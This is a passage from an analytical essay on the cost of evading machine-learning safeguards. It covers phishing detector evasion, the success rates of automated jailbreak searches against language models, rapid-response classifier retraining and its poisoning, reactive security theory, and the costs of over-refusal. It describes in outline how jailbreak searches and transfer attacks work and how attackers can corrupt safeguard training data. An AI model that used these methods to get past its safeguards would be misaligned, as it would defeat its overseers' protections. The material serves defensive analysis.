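To see what attackers do in practice, the researchers examined a commercial phishing detector that analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. They looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. The attackers used simple tricks, such as altering the company's name in the logo (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients or a systematic search.

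However, the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The attack of Sethi and colleagues is designed to produce pages that are classified with high confidence, so the sample would miss a skilled attacker's best work. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that you can rarely tell from a finished page how someone made it. Their evidence shows that crude methods are common and often work, but we can't conclude from it that sophisticated ones are rare.

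*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) has been influential in research on network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats its finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but cites the 2022 paper for this and so doesn't independently confirm it. The 2026 paper also argues that most defences against such attacks are burdensome and achieve little in this field.

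A 2021 contest gave a better idea of the effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they still looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned scores. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two used the fewest queries but finished on the 42nd and last day, partly because they waited to see how others were doing. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with almost 10,000 queries had probably automated its attack and needed little human effort.

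The attacker's costs above leave out labour, which can be the largest cost. At a hypothetical wage of $200 a day, 12 days of work cost $2,400, while 608 queries at $0.0005 each cost about 30 cents. In a talk about their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that only three of the 88 research papers they had reviewed gave a cost in dollars, and that none counted human effort.

### Cheap early successes and automated search

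Cost barriers do little to stop attackers whose first few attempts work. *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) describes a program that generated a new misleading web address in 23 milliseconds. The addresses evaded the detectors 66 per cent of the time when they imitated famous companies and 85 per cent when they imitated less popular ones. Registering an address cost a median of $11.99 a year. If attempts were independent, an attacker who imitated a famous company would spend an average of about $18 per successful address.

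Language models show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* includes a tree search in which an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weakest and revises the rest, for up to three rounds. The first round produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. (These totals differ from the numbers of jailbreaks that the judges confirmed, which were 393 and 685.)

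This finding can support either side. Extra search gained the attacker little, so a persistent attacker may not do much better than a casual one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also reports diminishing returns when an attack tries more options at each step. But if extra queries are worth little to attackers, they lose little when those queries become harder to make.

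The least demanding attack in the study reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, without using the model's reply. It succeeded for 7.6 per cent of requests against Fable 5.1, compared with 8.8 per cent for the tree search. If every failure counted as a flag, an attacker who tried one request after another would get about eight harmful answers before the hundredth flag closed the account. An attacker who wanted one particular answer would usually get nothing from this method, so the distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks also matters when measuring an attacker's effort.

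Automation reduces the labour cost of attacks. In the study, an open model with its refusals removed, running on local graphics processors, wrote all the attacks that responded to refusals, and no human expert took part. The software that ran the attacks is open source. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, argued that building a tool that could produce varied attacks without an obvious signature was more expensive than the optimisation. Free tools and capable open models make such a tool cheaper to build.

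Queries still cost money. The researchers abandoned one attack on Fable 5.1 when they ran out of credit. It could send up to 96 prompts for each of 7,826 requests, or about 750,000 prompts in total. An attacker with a single request would need at most 96 prompts, so the cost limits broad surveys more than individual attacks.

Human testing can also mislead us about the cost of an automated search. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that by January 2026 Anthropic's methods had achieved zero universal jailbreaks for the first time. The following month, Davies and colleagues reported an automated search that found one, though perhaps against a different version of the classifiers. Building that search took months, but anyone with the finished program could run it again cheaply.

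### What delay buys

A delay is useful if the defender uses it. Sethi and colleagues distinguish proactive security, which increases the time an attacker needs, from reactive security, which shortens the time a defender takes to notice an attack and retrain the model. In a simple cycle, the attacker needs *A* days to find a way in and the defender then needs *D* days to close it, so the system is open for *D*/(*A* + *D*) of the time. With *A* = 9 and *D* = 1, that is 10 per cent. Either doubling *A* or halving *D* reduces it to about 5 per cent.

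*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines when reacting can match planning ahead. In its model, an attacker chooses a path through a system and earns the rewards along it. The defender divides a fixed budget *B* among the steps, and each unit spent on a step raises the attacker's cost of using it. The defender tries to lower the return on attack, which is the attacker's payoff divided by the cost, but never blocks an attack completely. Attackers whose return falls far enough are likely to give up or choose another victim.

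The reactive defender starts without knowing the rewards. After each attack, the defender increases the weight of the steps the attacker used and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. For example, suppose there are two equally exposed ways in, and each attack doubles the weight of the one it uses. After three attacks on the first, the defender spends eight ninths of the budget there. If the attacker then switches to the second, the two weights are equal after three more attacks.

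Barth and colleagues proved that, after *T* attacks on a system with *m* possible steps, the attacker's average profit exceeds the profit against the best fixed defence by at most

*B*√(ln *m*/(2*T*)) + *B*(ln *m* + *u*)/*T*,

where *u* depends on how hard the steps are to defend. With ten steps and *u* = 1, the excess is at most 14 per cent of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.1 per cent after 10,000. The reactive defender can even do better than a planner who misjudges what attackers want. If only one of *n* equally exposed targets is valuable and the planner doesn't know which, an even split puts just 1/*n* of the budget where it matters.

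The proof requires that the defender can see the attacks, can move the budget freely, and can survive each attack. Most spam filters meet the last condition, but a safeguard against biological weapons may not, because one successful attack could be catastrophic. Some weaknesses also take a long time to repair. In a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic allows a higher rating when no fix is available in the near term. A jailbreak also gets a higher rating if it takes little skill to use or is already public, and a lower one if finding it takes months of specialist work.

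Defenders can repair a weakness quickly when they have an example of the attack. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that learn from a few successful jailbreaks. The best one generated similar examples and retrained a classifier on them. After seeing one example of each of six attack strategies, it cut success rates more than 240-fold for attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for unfamiliar ones. The figure for unfamiliar attacks matters more against an attacker who adapts. A 15-fold reduction would lower a 30 per cent success rate to 2 per cent, but an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic's safeguards use this approach and that attackers can corrupt the generated training data to make the classifier block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks.

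### Replacing a model before attackers learn it

A defender who can't detect attacks can still replace the model on a schedule. If the hypothetical attacker sends 10,000 queries a day to avoid notice, the 500,000-query attack takes 50 days, so monthly replacement would interrupt it. The same schedule wouldn't protect a linear filter with 46 features, which an attacker can learn in about 460 queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the detector keeps changing.

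Replacing a model sets attackers back only if their old attacks fail on the new one. An attack transfers if an input designed to fool one model also fools another. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that attacks relying on transfer trigger no flags during the search, but that they succeed less often because the input is not designed for the target. The previous version of a model is likely to be a particularly good substitute for the new one. Vorobeychik and Li found that even filters with separate sets of features became more alike as the training data grew, so retraining on nearly the same data may change very little.

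Transfer reduces the benefit in the cycle above. If the old attack has a 50 per cent chance of still working after each repair, the attacker needs 4.5 days on average to get back in instead of 9, and the system is open 18 per cent of the time instead of 10. If every old attack transferred, the repairs would achieve nothing.

A replacement can also be easier to attack. Across the two attack methods that the jailbreak study used on all three models, attacks succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.2 per cent against the newer Fable 5.1. The researchers used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. The models' weaknesses barely overlapped. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as ransomware, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation. This suggests that some attackers would have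 to start again after a model was replaced, but the study didn't test whether the same prompts worked on each model.

### What the defence costs everyone else

A defence burdens honest users every day, while the attacker bears the expense of an attack only once. A filter that reverses a fifth of its verdicts would wrongly reject about 200,000 of every million legitimate pages, even if it would otherwise make no mistakes. Randomised smoothing also reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Closing accounts is less burdensome if flags are accurate. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, an honest user would reach 10 flags after about 1,000 queries and 100 flags after about 10,000. The stricter 10-flag rule, which multiplied the invented attacker's account costs by ten, would therefore also close far more honest accounts.

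The main drawback of Anthropic's recent safeguards is that they wrongly refuse some requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company made the safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added to stop one jailbreak technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to the same announcement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Quick fixes can therefore make a model less useful, at least at first.

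Some of the people affected defend computer systems. Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with the owner's permission, until it can better ensure that only legitimate users have access. In biology, the company knowingly accepted many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that blocked requests went to a less capable model, and justifies this on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

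Whether raising the attacker's cost is worth it depends on the harm at stake. Suppose a service handles a million honest requests a day, a stricter classifier wrongly refuses another 1 per cent of them, and each refusal costs 10 cents in lost business. The company loses $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is too much to pay to prevent spam that does a few thousand dollars of damage, but little compared with the damage from a serious biological attack.

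These burdens also tend to accumulate. Katz and Livshits (2016) observe in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms* that attackers drop old methods when better ones appear, while defenders rarely remove old protections, because they often can't prove they no longer need them. As a result, performance slows, and maintenance and false positives increase. Katz and Livshits propose adjusting defences to current evidence of attacks. This is difficult because a protection nobody attacks may be obsolete, or it may be the reason attackers went elsewhere.
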